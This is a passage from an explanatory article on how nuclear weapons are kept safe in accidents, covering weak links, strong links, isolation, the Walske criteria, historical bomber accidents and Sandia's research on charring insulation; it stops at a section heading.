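# Weak links in nuclear weapon safety: components designed to fail first and permanently

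## Nuclear weapon accidents and the three design principles

A weak link is a component that a nuclear weapon needs in order to detonate and that engineers design to fail early and permanently in an accident. A common example is a capacitor that stores the electrical energy for firing the detonators and is made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. If burning jet fuel engulfs the weapon, the capacitor melts while the switches and barriers that keep firing energy away from the detonators still work. After that the weapon cannot fire, even if the switches then fail.

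The idea came from research between 1968 and 1972 at Sandia National Laboratories, which provides the arming, firing and safety systems of American nuclear weapons. By then American bombers had been crashing and burning with nuclear weapons aboard for nearly twenty years. The Defense Department counts 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, in summaries that the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints with comments. None produced even a partial nuclear detonation.

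### From loose capsules to sealed weapons

A nuclear weapon combines chemical high explosive with fissile material, usually plutonium or enriched uranium. In many early bombs the fissile material came as a removable capsule. Crews carried it in a separate container and inserted it by hand, often in the bomb bay on the way to the target. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, a 1998 paper by Sandia engineers Plummer and Greenwood, calls this the ultimate in detonation safety, because there was no nuclear weapon to detonate until the capsule was inserted.

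In April 1950 a B-29 flew into a mountain in New Mexico three minutes after take-off, killing its crew. The bomb's case broke up and some of its explosive burned, but the capsule was not in the bomb. In March 1958 a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb near Florence, South Carolina, and the high explosive went off on impact, injuring several people. The aircraft carried no capsule. In both accidents the bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without its capsule, so safety did not depend on a switch staying open or a barrier holding.

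*The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) lists three drawbacks of capsules: loose nuclear material was hard to track, workers received extra radiation, and nobody could realistically insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight. Fear of a surprise attack also left less and less time to assemble weapons. In the late 1950s designers therefore moved to the sealed-pit weapon, in which the factory installs the fissile material (the "pit") alongside the high explosive and leaves it there.

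Every weapon on an alert bomber was now complete, and its safety depended on switches and sensors that were not very good. According to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by the Sandia engineer Weaver, small motors powered by the aircraft's ordinary 28-volt supply drove many of the "ready/safe" switches, so a short circuit could arm a bomb just as a crew member could. Other devices sensed acceleration or air pressure and closed when the readings matched those of a real delivery.

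In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor". But a 1959 Sandia study acknowledged that safety was a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the military wanted weapons ready for use. Both documents are in the National Security Archive's collection of declassified papers, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

### Four accidents and their lessons

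On 24 January 1961 a B-52 lost its right wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina. It was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. Two multi-megaton Mark 39 bombs fell out as the aircraft broke up. One came down under its parachute with little damage, and the other fell free and broke apart. Sandia's analysis, which the National Security Archive summarises, found that the break-up had pulled out safing pins, which a person normally had to remove, and had started the fuzing sequence in both bombs. An arming switch still set to "safe" kept the bomb on the parachute from detonating.

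Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in 1969. In a memo that Montana Public Radio (2013) reported when it was released, Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe. He counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb, three of which the break-up and fall had damaged or activated. Daniel Ellsberg, quoted by the Center for Defense Information, put the number at five out of six. Only one switch was left by either count, but Jones's is probably the better one because it comes from inside the laboratory.

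The second bomb is in one respect more worrying, because a crash could evidently operate the mechanism that had saved the other bomb. Hitting the ground had turned the indicator of its arming switch from "safe" to "armed", while also wrecking the contacts. The bomb was not close to detonating, because its parachute never opened and so the timer never started its high-voltage battery.

The main lesson of Goldsboro was that an accident can resemble a deliberate release. A bomb that drops out of a disintegrating aircraft falls in much the same way as one released by its crew, so a sensor of height or acceleration gives much the same reading in both cases. Adding more sensors of that kind would not have helped much. The weapon needed a signal of human intent that a fall could not produce.

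On 8 December 1964, a B-58 was taxiing on ice at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana when the jet blast of the aircraft in front helped push it off the taxiway. It hit a concrete electrical manhole box and caught fire, and parts of the five nuclear weapons on board burned. Wolfgang points out that the bombs were exposed to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. In *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, Donnell (2011) concludes from accidents like this that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity can all occur in one accident, and that designers should assume they will occur together or follow one another in the worst possible order. Passing separate fire and crush tests is not enough to meet that standard.

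On 17 January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. One of its four bombs came to rest on land, and another sank in the sea, where searchers did not recover it until April. According to the Defense Department, the high explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material, though the National Security Archive counts three explosions. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. There was no nuclear yield, but exploding the chemical charge in a sealed weapon is enough to spread plutonium.

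Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. The accident destroyed all four of its weapons, which contaminated the ice. The Air Force had only cut back its airborne alert after Palomares, but it ended the flights the day after Thule. The Defense Department also cites their cost and the arrival of dependable long-range missiles as reasons. Thule showed how much safety had come to depend on preventing accidents, but ending the flights removed only one source of them. Part of the bomber force stayed on alert on the ground, where the Bunker Hill fire had happened, and weapons still had to be transported.

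### The Walske criteria

In the 1960s, a typical requirement limited the probability of a premature detonation to one in a million, without specifying whether this was per weapon, per accident or on some other basis. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) recounts how this troubled Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. If the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the national risk would be roughly 10,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a hundred, which no politician could defend. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million for each weapon in each accident.

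Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 settled the matter with two limits. Both apply before the weapon receives its prearm signal, the signal that must come before final arming and firing. (For missile warheads the letter uses the moment of launch.)

- In normal environments, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed 1 in 10⁹, one in a billion, per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, it must not exceed 1 in 10⁶, one in a million, per weapon exposure or accident.

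Normal environments are the expected conditions of storage, handling and use, in which the weapon must stay fully reliable. Abnormal environments are accidents, such as crashes, fuel fires or lightning strikes, in which the weapon need not work but must stay safe. With the first limit, Walske calculated a probability of one in 100,000 for 10,000 weapons over their lifetimes. The second limit is a conditional probability that assumes the accident has happened, so a designer cannot meet it by arguing that crashes are rare.

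For these purposes, a nuclear detonation is a release of nuclear energy greater than that of four pounds of TNT. This threshold belongs to a separate requirement, "one-point safety", and is not in the March letter. According to Stevens, one-point safety already had a four-pound limit in 1963. A letter of 3 April 1968 restated the requirement as a probability: if the high explosive detonates from any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT equivalent must not exceed one in a million. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear matters, now defines "nuclear detonation" by the four-pound figure for all safety purposes, and Wolfgang includes it in both of Walske's limits.

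One-point safety is a property of the explosive and nuclear package. It covers accidents like the one at Palomares, where the explosive went off by itself. Weak links address a different danger, present at Goldsboro, that energy could reach the detonators and fire the weapon as designed.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

Sandia's method for meeting Walske's limits is called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. Weaver reports that only half the weapons in the stockpile had it in 1990, about two decades after engineers first recommended it. The method is based on three principles, which are easiest to understand as ways to make up for one another's shortcomings.

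Isolation means keeping energy that could fire the weapon away from the parts needed for detonation. Designers put those parts inside an energy barrier, typically a closed metal shell that keeps out lightning and stray current. The volume inside is called the exclusion region. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe. But it would also make the weapon useless, because firing it on purpose takes energy from outside, so the barrier must have a way to let that energy in.

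Firing energy enters through a strong link, a rugged switch that forms part of the barrier and blocks the energy until it receives the correct signal. All strong links so far have been mechanical. The signal follows the second principle, incompatibility, which means using enabling signals or energy that nature and accidents will not reproduce. The "unique signal" that opens a strong link is a pattern of pulses, often 24 events long, and most strong links allow only one try, locking after a single wrong event. Designers want the odds of an accident generating the pattern to be far below one in a million. One strong link responds to a pattern that a person must enter and that the weapon does not store, which supplies the sign of intent missing at Goldsboro. A second responds to a pattern that goes with the weapon's proper trajectory.

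Incompatibility also applies to the form of energy that the firing system accepts. Wolfgang gives the example of 440-volt three-phase power, which a designer should avoid because commercial supplies commonly use it. The choice also affects isolation. Every barrier leaks a little, as Donnell notes, and the form of energy determines how much leakage is tolerable.

Neither principle is enough in a severe fire. Any metal shell will eventually melt or rupture, and so will any switch mounted in it. A thicker shell only delays this, and nobody can predict how long or how hot the next fire will be. The third principle, inoperability, therefore requires that parts needed for detonation become predictably unable to function. Designers accept that the barrier will fail at some level of stress and make sure that an essential part, the weak link, has already failed at a lower level. In a sense this restores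 the protection of the removable capsule, because the weapon again lacks a working part it needs to detonate, but here the accident itself disables the part.

### The layout along the firing path

Wolfgang illustrates the arrangement with a deliberately notional drawing that represents no actual weapon. Simplified into one line, the path runs like this:

signal from aircraft or missile → on/off switch → first strong link → second strong link → weak link → detonators

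The strong links sit in the wall of the exclusion region, and the weak link sits inside it, ideally close enough to the strong links to be exposed to the same heat. Wolfgang draws the strong links as a combination lock and a padlock, and the weak link as an ice cream bar that must be whole for the weapon to work.

Each of the three switches has a probability of failure of at most one in a thousand, where failure means enabling too early. Engineers settle for that number because they can hope to demonstrate it. To verify a single device at one in a million they would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of units, far more than a weapon programme ever builds. Two strong links in series give the same figure by multiplication:

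10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

The on/off switch contributes another factor of a thousand in normal conditions, for one in a billion. These are Walske's two limits.

The multiplication holds only if the failures are independent. The probability that both strong links fail is the probability that the first fails times the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If a shared cause raised the second probability from one in a thousand to one in ten, the chance of both failing would be one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the requirement allows. Designers therefore use two different mechanisms with two different patterns, but Weaver concedes that true independence gets harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

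Wolfgang then considers how the layout would perform in two accidents. In the first, a power line falls across the weapon during a road crash. The crash has damaged and bypassed the on/off switch, and the weak link is intact because electricity alone has not heated it. Both strong links still hold, so the weapon meets the one-in-a-million limit without relying on the weak link.

In the second accident, the vehicle's fuel also catches fire. Each strong link keeps its rated failure probability of one in a thousand for a while, but as it heats up, that probability rises to an unknown value. If the live power line is still there when the strong links fail, firing energy may have a path inward. The weapon is protected at that point because the weak link permanently failed long before. If the strong links degraded while the weak link still worked, the weapon would not necessarily detonate, since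 energy of the right kind would still have to get through, but nobody could quantify its safety any longer.

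## Why accidental failure cannot be relied on

Tests at Sandia between 1969 and 1972 showed that engineers had no good grounds for counting on accidental damage to keep a nuclear weapon safe. They had relied on it in their safety arguments through the 1950s and much of the 1960s, because a severe fire ruins most of a weapon's parts, whether or not one of them is a weak link. Wires burn through, solder melts, and a weapon in that state looks very unlikely to work.

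A weak link also protects by breaking, but engineers know more about the break beforehand. According to Donnell, Sandia calls something predictable only if it is certain to happen because of attributes that engineers can identify, analyse, test, control and verify. An ordinary solder joint does not meet this standard. It melts at a fairly low temperature, as the material in a weak-link capacitor does, but its designer chose it to carry current, and nobody established what the rest of the circuit would do once it melted.

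### Duds and melted solder

Plummer and Greenwood describe two assumptions behind the older analyses. One was that a fault to ground, a short circuit from a live conductor to the weapon's frame or common return wire, would leave the weapon a dud, presumably because the current would drain away instead of reaching the firing circuit. The other was that soldered joints would melt in a fire and leave gaps that current could not cross.

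Analysts modeled accidents with large tables of probabilities and with fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an analyst enters every ground fault as a safe outcome, every accident that includes one counts as safe, and making the model more elaborate does not correct this mistake. The models also considered only one kind of accident stress at a time, although a crash can cause several at once.

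After a ground fault, the supply may keep feeding current into a conductor not designed to carry so much, and the heat damages whatever is next to it. Plummer and Greenwood warn that the damage can spread and make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict, and Donnell adds that some short circuits could create conditions more dangerous than the original fault.

The solder assumption has a different weakness. A melted joint breaks one current path, which helps only if there is no other path, and a fire tends to create new ones. Molten solder also still conducts electricity. Where it flows depends on how the wreckage is oriented, and it hardens again when the fire goes out. Plummer and Greenwood say the basic error of the period was that designers expected charred insulation or melted solder to serve as a safety device in an accident.

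Someone defending the old practice could have pointed to the record, since no accident had ever produced a nuclear detonation. But the record is too short to prove much. Take all 32 accidents that the Defense Department counts up to 1980, and suppose each had the same probability p of a detonation. The chance of seeing none is

(1 − p)³²

and this stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 9 per cent. So 32 accidents without a detonation rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only a risk greater than about one in eleven per accident. The requirement is one in a million. Even this overstates what the record can tell us, because several of the early bombs had no capsule aboard. Weaver makes the same point without the arithmetic: too few weapons had been through accidents to support any meaningful statistics.

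### Insulation that turns into a conductor

In 1968 Sandia set up a nuclear safety department under William Stevens, who recruited Stan Spray to lead its design group. Stevens remembers proposing to management that a handful of engineers take about two years to find a new approach that improved safety by orders of magnitude, and that the group disband if they failed. He is not sure that management ever formally accepted.

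Starting in 1969, Spray's group and several of Sandia's materials organisations exposed common weapon materials to severe accident conditions. Their goal, which Stevens later called naive, was to write a handbook that designers could use to work out how any component inside the exclusion region would behave in an accident, as engineers could already do for normal use.

For the first two years they mainly tested bare items, such as samples of the plastic that coats copper wire. In 1971 and 1972 they moved on to encapsulated parts, such as printed circuit boards that the manufacturer had surrounded with plastic for protection. By early 1972 they had a result that Stevens calls startling and alarming. Every combination of circuit board and plastic they tested had a range of temperatures and heating times in which engineers should expect the insulation to char and short separate circuits together.

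Insulating plastics are organic compounds that may burn away where air can reach them. Deep inside a sealed block, however, there is little oxygen, so the plastic decomposes and leaves behind carbon, which conducts electricity. Sandia's engineers summarized this in a graph they called the Kepler curve, after Glen Kepler, whose department did the work. It plots the electrical resistance of a typical organic insulator against temperature in an oxygen-free environment. As the material heats up, it begins to decompose irreversibly, and its resistance drops into a range labeled on the graph as a low-resistance zone.

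Plummer and Greenwood explain that engineers had protected critical circuits by leaving generous space between them and keeping important cables apart. Fire undermined this practice, one of the main safety measures of the time, because the space on a circuit board consists of insulation, which chars and conducts electricity when it gets hot enough. The plastic that manufacturers had added to protect the board supplied more material to char.

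The charring of plastic into carbon is also permanent, so a failure can be irreversible and still be dangerous. Engineers could predict that shorts would occur, but not which conductors would be joined or in what order, so they could not say whether firing energy would get through.

Spray's department collected damaged hardware in what Weaver calls a "burned board room" and showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials. They could see how wires from opposite sides of a warhead might come into contact, and how an impact or a stray signal might force a switch closed. A burned circuit board was probably more persuasive than another fault tree, because the people who drew the fault trees had assumed that the board would fail safely.

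### The W72 circuit board

One test concerned the W72, the nuclear warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. Its development was complete, and the factory had just started production, with about five made for the stockpile. Engineers took an encapsulated circuit board of the type used in the W72 and passed very high currents through a ground circuit to simulate an electrical fault.

This came close to testing the dud assumption directly. A large current was flowing to ground, which by the old reasoning should have left the weapon harmless. When the engineers cut away the top layer of plastic, they found charring and splattered metal that had formed new conducting paths between circuits. The fault current had produced the heat for this without a fire.

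According to Stevens, Sandia's management immediately urged the government's Albuquerque office to halt production and recall the warheads that the military had received but not yet deployed. Engineers added electrical fuses to the recalled units and the rest of the production run to stop such large currents from flowing. Stevens counts this as at least the fifth time that the weapons laboratories had warned of a safety flaw in their own designs.

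A fuse is designed to fail, though it is not a weak link. Its conductor melts at a chosen current and breaks the circuit at a chosen place. Engineers had hoped solder would do roughly the same, but a fuse's designers choose its material and location and can test the result. However, a fuse does not permanently disable the weapon, and because it responds to excess current, it would not help if a fire charred the insulation while the circuit was carrying only a normal current.

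The test shows that a ground fault can create dangerous connections on a real weapon's circuit board, but not that a W72 would have detonated or how often such a fault would occur in a crash. These uncertainties hardly mattered to the decision to recall the warheads, because the old safety argument depended on ground faults being harmless, and the one in the test was not.

### An electric stove with too many ways to fail

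Project HOTPOINT tested whether a sufficiently powerful computer could list all the unexpected ways circuits can fail and add up their probabilities.

Dick Worrell had developed a computer program called EVENTPOINT to solve equations for the reliability of weapons. Stevens's department adapted it to look for ways an electrical system could malfunction and become unsafe. Using a real weapon circuit would have meant imposing security rules on an outside contractor, so the engineers drew an unclassified circuit for an imaginary electric stove. The circuit's switching functions were reasonably representative of those in early American nuclear weapons.

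Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer suggested so many potential failure paths that Stevens judged it clearly impractical to consider them all, even though he believed his department's software, EVENTPOINT, was the best tool in the country for solving fault trees. He says a major study of nuclear reactor safety confirmed his view of the software some five years later.

Charring makes the problem worse, because it can join conductors that a circuit drawing shows as separate. Suppose a board has 100 conductors. The number of pairs is

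100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

and if a fire could short any of those pairs, or not, independently of the rest, there would be 2⁴⁹⁵⁰ possible patterns of damage, a number nearly 1,500 digits long. Most of the patterns would be physically absurd, since distant conductors rarely touch. But an analyst would need a detailed account of the fire and the wreckage to know which ones to discard, and nobody has that before the accident.

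Faster computers would help with the stove but would not supply the missing probabilities. The systems-study staff at Sandia had to review fault trees from military contractors that claimed overall probabilities such as 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, when there was clearly no accident data to derive them from. Stevens says his disenchantment with these figures was a prime motive for seeking a new approach. He and Don Gregson, a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site, agreed not to assign probability estimates in their analyses of nuclear safety.

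### A different question about the fire

Stevens later wrote down three guidelines for the project from memory, having found no document from the time that listed them. He invited correction, and his list may be neater than the original discussions were.

The new approach was not supposed to depend on probabilistic arguments. Stevens wanted to be able to put the safety hardware on a table, state how each piece would behave in an accident and invite sceptics to prove him wrong. His department still encouraged fault trees to show the logic of a design and to check whether the argument could plausibly succeed. In late 1969 Stevens also proposed probabilistic models for comparing the risks of different weapon operations, to help decide where to spend money. Rough estimates can be good enough for that kind of ranking even when they are useless as proof that a weapon meets a one-in-a-million limit.

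The second guideline called for a "simplifying notion", a simple pattern of behaviour based on well-understood physical properties. This changed the engineers' question from how a system would behave in a fire to, in Stevens's words, "Will the system behave in a fire in the way we have predicted beforehand?"

Predicting how a whole weapon will behave in an accidental fire is unmanageable, because the prediction has to cover every part and every possible fire. Designers instead choose the behaviour they want and build a few parts to produce it. For example, they might predict that a capacitor will melt before a switch gives way. Unintended connections in charred wiring elsewhere then don't matter, provided that the energy they carry cannot get past the barrier before the capacitor has failed permanently. The prediction could be wrong, but because it concerns only particular parts, engineers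 can test it by heating those parts in a furnace.

The third guideline was to understand abnormal environments in depth, and it led to the charring experiments. Such depth is compatible with the wish for simplicity, because engineers need to know a good deal about burning materials before they can say which properties are dependable. The handbook they never managed to write would have had to cover all the materials in the exclusion region, whereas a weak link requires the same depth of knowledge about very few.

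Stevens dates the resulting combination of weak link, strong link and exclusion region to the middle of 1969. A draft paper describing it circulated inside Sandia on 28 April 1970, and on 17 November 1970 he briefed the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee. By these dates, the group had the idea in the year the materials work began, well before the results on encapsulated boards were in. The usual account, as Weaver gives it, puts the shocking experiments first and has the new plan follow within two years. The group seems to have had the idea because calculating every failure was hopeless, and the burned boards then made it very hard to argue against.

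Sandia also studied alternatives to weak links. Project CRESCENT, which ran from 1968 to 1970, examined a bomb tough enough to survive almost any accident, chiefly to keep its high explosive from going off and scattering plutonium. The case and insulation would have added several inches to the bomb's diameter and a proportional amount of weight, which the Air Force was unlikely to accept. Stevens also considered a more drastic form of designed failure, a mechanism that would destroy the weapon in a severe accident by deliberately setting off the high explosive. This would have prevented a nuclear detonation but scattered plutonium, which CRESCENT was meant to avoid. A group he commissioned to find a level of plutonium risk that the public might accept concluded that the limit would put intolerable constraints on weapon design. A capacitor that melts does not require the extra size and weight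 or cause a plutonium release.

### What a designed failure still takes on trust

With the new approach, engineers no longer need an exact description of the accident, and they can concentrate testing and quality control on a few parts. Sandia came to regard it as a general method. *A thematic approach to system safety* presents a version for designing other inherently safe systems, and traces it to the realisation that standard engineering practice could not give enough assurance for nuclear weapons.

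Weak-link safety depends on designers identifying every way the weapon could fire. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) sorts these into three "doors". The front door is operation of the detonators by the intended power source or another suitable source inside the weapon. The side door is operation of the detonators by energy from anywhere else. The back door is direct initiation of the high explosive, with the detonators playing little or no part. A melted firing capacitor removes the intended source but does not stop a stray current from reaching the detonators directly. Designers need a separate argument for that route, and testing the capacitor in a furnace will not show whether they have overlooked it.

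The factory must also have built the part as the designers intended. Engineers can't check this by burning the actual weapon, because such a test usually destroys the hardware. Donnell argues that nobody can "test in" safety, because full accident tests are extremely expensive, suitable facilities do not always exist, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident. Sandia instead tightly controls materials and manufacturing, and tests samples from the stockpile over the years. A supplier who substituted a plastic with a higher melting point could change the order in which parts fail without changing how the weapon works in normal use.

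Nor did the numbers go away, because Walske's limits are probabilities. Engineers had hoped to demonstrate the one-in-a-thousand limit for each safety subsystem by testing, but Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 per cent confidence that one subsystem meets the limit, in one particular set of conditions. The figure comes from solving

0.999ⁿ = 0.5

which gives n ≈ 693. For 95 per cent confidence the number rises to nearly 3,000. Brewer therefore says that Sandia "asserts" that its weapons meet the requirements, on the basis of physical first principles, limited testing, quality control and expert judgement.

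This is a weaker claim than proof, and it relies heavily on expert judgement, as did the old assumptions about solder and ground faults. But the claims are now few and specific enough for other people to challenge, and Sandia pays people to do so. Stevens insisted that his department was there to develop and promote new safety concepts, and that he never asked it to police other engineers. Its present-day successor comes much closer to policing them. Brewer describes a group with its own funding and direct access to Sandia's executives, which can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety at any point in the weapon's life.

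## What makes a component a weak link

Sandia formally defines a weak link, according to Donnell, as a detonation-critical element that "fails predictably and irreversibly in specific abnormal environments" on the basis of first principles of physics and chemistry. A component is detonation-critical if losing it rules out a nuclear detonation. First principles are inherent properties such as melting temperature, electrical conductivity and tensile strength.

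This wording leaves out two things the method depends on. One is the order of failure, which appears instead in Sandia's definition of assured safety, the state in which isolation holds until the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable. The other is how the part should fail. Brewer, in *Nuclear Safety Design Principles & the Concept of Independence*, adds that a weak link acts passively, without needing power or a command. Combining these documents gives five conditions:

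- The weapon cannot detonate without the part, and nothing else can do the part's job.
- The part's failure is irreversible.
- It fails passively.
- It fails at a known level of stress, low but above anything in normal service.
- It fails before isolation is lost.

### Nothing else can do the part's job

A weak link must be a part the weapon cannot work without. If a weapon has two capacitors and either one can store enough energy to fire it, the weapon still works after a blaze melts one of them as intended. Engineers often duplicate parts in this way to improve reliability, but here the spare makes the weapon less safe. The pair could serve as a weak link only if the blaze reliably destroyed both in time.

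A parallel path is harder to spot when nobody intended it. A power supply with an unrelated job might produce energy that can fire the detonators, and a crash might connect the two. Sandia Laboratories' *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments* (1972) addresses this through incompatibility. The firing set, which stores and delivers the firing energy, should be the only source in the weapon that can fire the detonators. A radar power supply or guidance system should be unable to do so even if damaged wiring connects it to them.

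Engineers therefore have to examine the whole weapon to establish that a capacitor is necessary. They have to repeat this after each modification, because a new power supply could make an unchanged capacitor unnecessary.

### Failure that lasts

A capacitor that stops holding a charge when hot but recovers when it cools would be a poor weak link. In a fire, it might stop working after ten minutes and the strong links might fail after thirty, which is the correct order. But if firefighters then put the fire out, the capacitor could hold a charge again an hour later, leaving the weapon with a working capacitor and no dependable barrier. A circuit breaker that resets has the same defect, since it may close again when it cools or when something jolts it.

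Sandia Laboratories therefore required that a weak link not regain "a significant portion of its former capability" once the stress has gone. How much is significant depends on what the detonators need. The energy in a capacitor is

E = ½CV²

where C is its capacitance and V its voltage. A damaged capacitor that can reach only 70 per cent of its former voltage, with the same capacitance, holds 0.7² = 0.49, or about half, of its former energy. If the detonators need a quarter of the original energy, the capacitor still works for this purpose, however badly burned it looks. Brewer makes the general point that designers cannot tell when a weapon has become inoperable until they know which kinds and amounts of energy can operate it.

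Most melted materials solidify again on cooling, so melting disables a part permanently only if it also does lasting damage to the part's structure. A capacitor, for example, consists of conductors separated by thin insulation. Once the insulation has melted and run, cooling will not put it back between them. *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009) lists dissolving and mechanical fracture among other ways of disabling a part, and each needs a similar argument for why the original arrangement cannot return.

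Chemistry can provide a stronger reason to expect a weak link to fail as designed. The Sandia National Laboratories patent *Thermally switchable dielectrics* describes capacitors insulated with a polymer that irreversibly becomes a conductor at a specific temperature. The polymer insulates well until it reaches that temperature, when small chemical groups break off its chain. The remaining material conducts electricity and drains the capacitor's charge. According to Sandia's *Weak-Link Capacitor*, the developers can choose the temperature range by choosing which groups to attach.

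This resembles the charring that alarmed Sandia's engineers, except that here they know where the new conductor will form. It forms between the two conductors that must stay apart for the capacitor to hold a charge, so it disables the capacitor.

### Parts that people can put back

Removing the capsule also makes a weapon inoperable, but a crew can put it back. Donnell describes another reversible arrangement in the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A green plug shorted the electrical circuits to keep the assembled bomb safe, and a red plug inserted before release completed the circuits.

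A weak link works until an accident disables it, whereas a reversible feature starts out disabled and someone has to enable it before the weapon can be used. The danger with the capsule is therefore that something other than the crew might insert it, and Brewer requires that reversible features not respond to any unintended form of energy. A capsule inserted by hand meets this requirement very well, because a fire won't move it from its container into the bomb. Some later designs inserted the capsule mechanically, which is more convenient, but a stray current might affect the mechanism.

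Removing the capsule also provides protection only until it is put back. If the bomber crashes after that, the weapon is complete, but a weak link could still disable it. Leaving the capsule out has the advantage in a mild accident, because the weapon is inoperable from the start. A weak link may survive such an accident and leave the weapon operable, so safety then depends on the strong links.

In Sandia's sense, a weak link's failure is irreversible if neither the accident nor its aftermath can make the part work again. A melted capacitor's failure does not count as reversible just because a technician could replace the part. Preventing a person from repairing the weapon is a matter of security.

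### Failing without help

Sandia Laboratories wanted weak links to depend on the "physics of failure" of their own materials, preferably with no separate device to cause the failure. A safety device with a temperature sensor and a small motor that permanently disconnects the firing circuit when the sensor gets hot could meet all the other conditions. But if a crash cut the device's power cable before the fire started, the weapon would be left without this protection.

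Sandia classifies safety features as inherent, passive or active, terms adapted from the nuclear power industry. They come from *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), in which the International Atomic Energy Agency tried to settle what reactor designers meant by them.

Inherent safety removes a hazard through the choice of materials or basic design. A plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong. Passive safety leaves the hazard in place and controls it through natural laws and the properties of materials. Active safety relies on something outside the device, such as a power supply or signal. Brewer gives the examples of a racing driver's harness, which is passive, and a car's airbag, which is active because it has to detect the crash and then inflate.

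Brewer's slides for the same 2014 conference talk rate inherent safety as "best", passive safety as "good" and active safety as "fine". The last two ratings apply only if the underlying physics and chemistry are solid in the relevant environments. The paper is stricter and allows active features only where inherent or passive ones are impossible. This preference suits nuclear weapons, which spend nearly all their lives in storage without power. An airliner has to keep flying to remain safe, so it cannot avoid active features such as running engines.

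Weak links come second in this ranking because they are passive safety features. A weapon without its capsule is inherently safe against nuclear detonation, but designers gave that up when they sealed the fissile material inside. Brewer's 2018 slides describe a passive feature as one that is already safe and does not have to change state, which would exclude a capacitor that must melt. The 2014 paper explicitly counts an energy-storage device that changes its physical state in a fuel fire as passive. This definition is more useful because the fire that creates the danger also supplies the heat that disables the part, so a crash cannot cut off the heat without also removing the danger.

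The IAEA warns that structural faults and deliberate interference can defeat passive devices, and that "fail-safe" means something only with respect to a stated kind of failure. A capacitor may be fail-safe with respect to heat but not crushing. Sandia's formal definition therefore specifies particular abnormal environments, and Sandia Laboratories acknowledged in 1972 that a weapon might need more than one weak link to cover the whole range of such environments.

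### A known level, and the right order

Suppose a factory makes capacitors whose insulation melts at very different temperatures from one batch to the next. Each capacitor is necessary for the weapon to work and eventually fails permanently on its own, but some fail on a hot day in storage and others outlast the strong links. Even if the average melting temperature is in the right range, the capacitors at the extremes are unsuitable as weak links.

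Sandia's predictability standard is meant to exclude such a part. According to Brewer, meeting the standard depends partly on the factory, which has to make the capacitor consistently and show that critical properties, such as the insulation's melting temperature, satisfy the requirements.

Even so, "predictable" is a slightly stronger word than engineers can justify. Sandia defines it as certain to happen, but Brewer adds in a footnote that people often take this to mean a high degree of confidence. First principles make that confidence reasonable, but they don't rule out a bad batch of polymer or a mistake about which property matters.

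The order of failure also depends on the strong links. If a low-melting capacitor sits inside thick insulation while the strong links are exposed to the flames, the strong links may fail first. The capacitor would still satisfy Donnell's definition of a weak link, but the weapon would not have assured safety. Designers therefore have to consider where the capacitor sits as well as what it is made of.

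Brewer distinguishes three standards for this order. In the design ideal, first principles guarantee the order at every level of every relevant environment. Assured safety requires it only up to the specified levels and in a "sufficiently predictable manner", which Brewer regards as the best that current knowledge allows. Asserted safety is what a real weapon achieves after its designers have made compromises for cost, reliability and military requirements, and noted any exceptions.

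### The capacitor and the explosive pellet

The low-melting firing capacitor can meet all five conditions for the intended route to detonation if its materials and position are suitable. The capacitor is not necessary for every route, since lightning or a stray current could still fire the detonators through Brewer's "side door".

Plummer and Greenwood describe a device that holds a small explosive pellet out of line between the detonator and the main charge. When the device receives the correct signal, it turns the pellet into line so that the detonation can pass through. It came from Lawrence Livermore, one of the two laboratories that design the nuclear explosive package. The designers wanted to guard against accidents that might expose the detonator cables, which have to leave the firing set and cross the barrier around the explosive package. Two types of weapon carried the device, along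 with an electrical strong link in the firing set.

The pellet is both the moving part of a strong link and the thermal weak link. As part of the strong link, it isolates the main charge from the detonator, and the correct signal can reverse this. Plummer and Greenwood do not explain what heat does to the pellet, but the definition of a weak link requires that the damaged pellet be unable to pass on a detonation, even if the mechanism later fails and lets it move into line.

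A stray current that fires the detonator directly bypasses the capacitor but not the pellet. The pellet is therefore necessary on more routes to detonation than the capacitor is, and it still protects the weapon if a crash tears the firing set away from the explosive package. Neither part helps if an impact or fire sets off the main charge directly. Protection against that depends on one-point safety and the design of the explosive.

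### Sprinklers, fuses and shear pins

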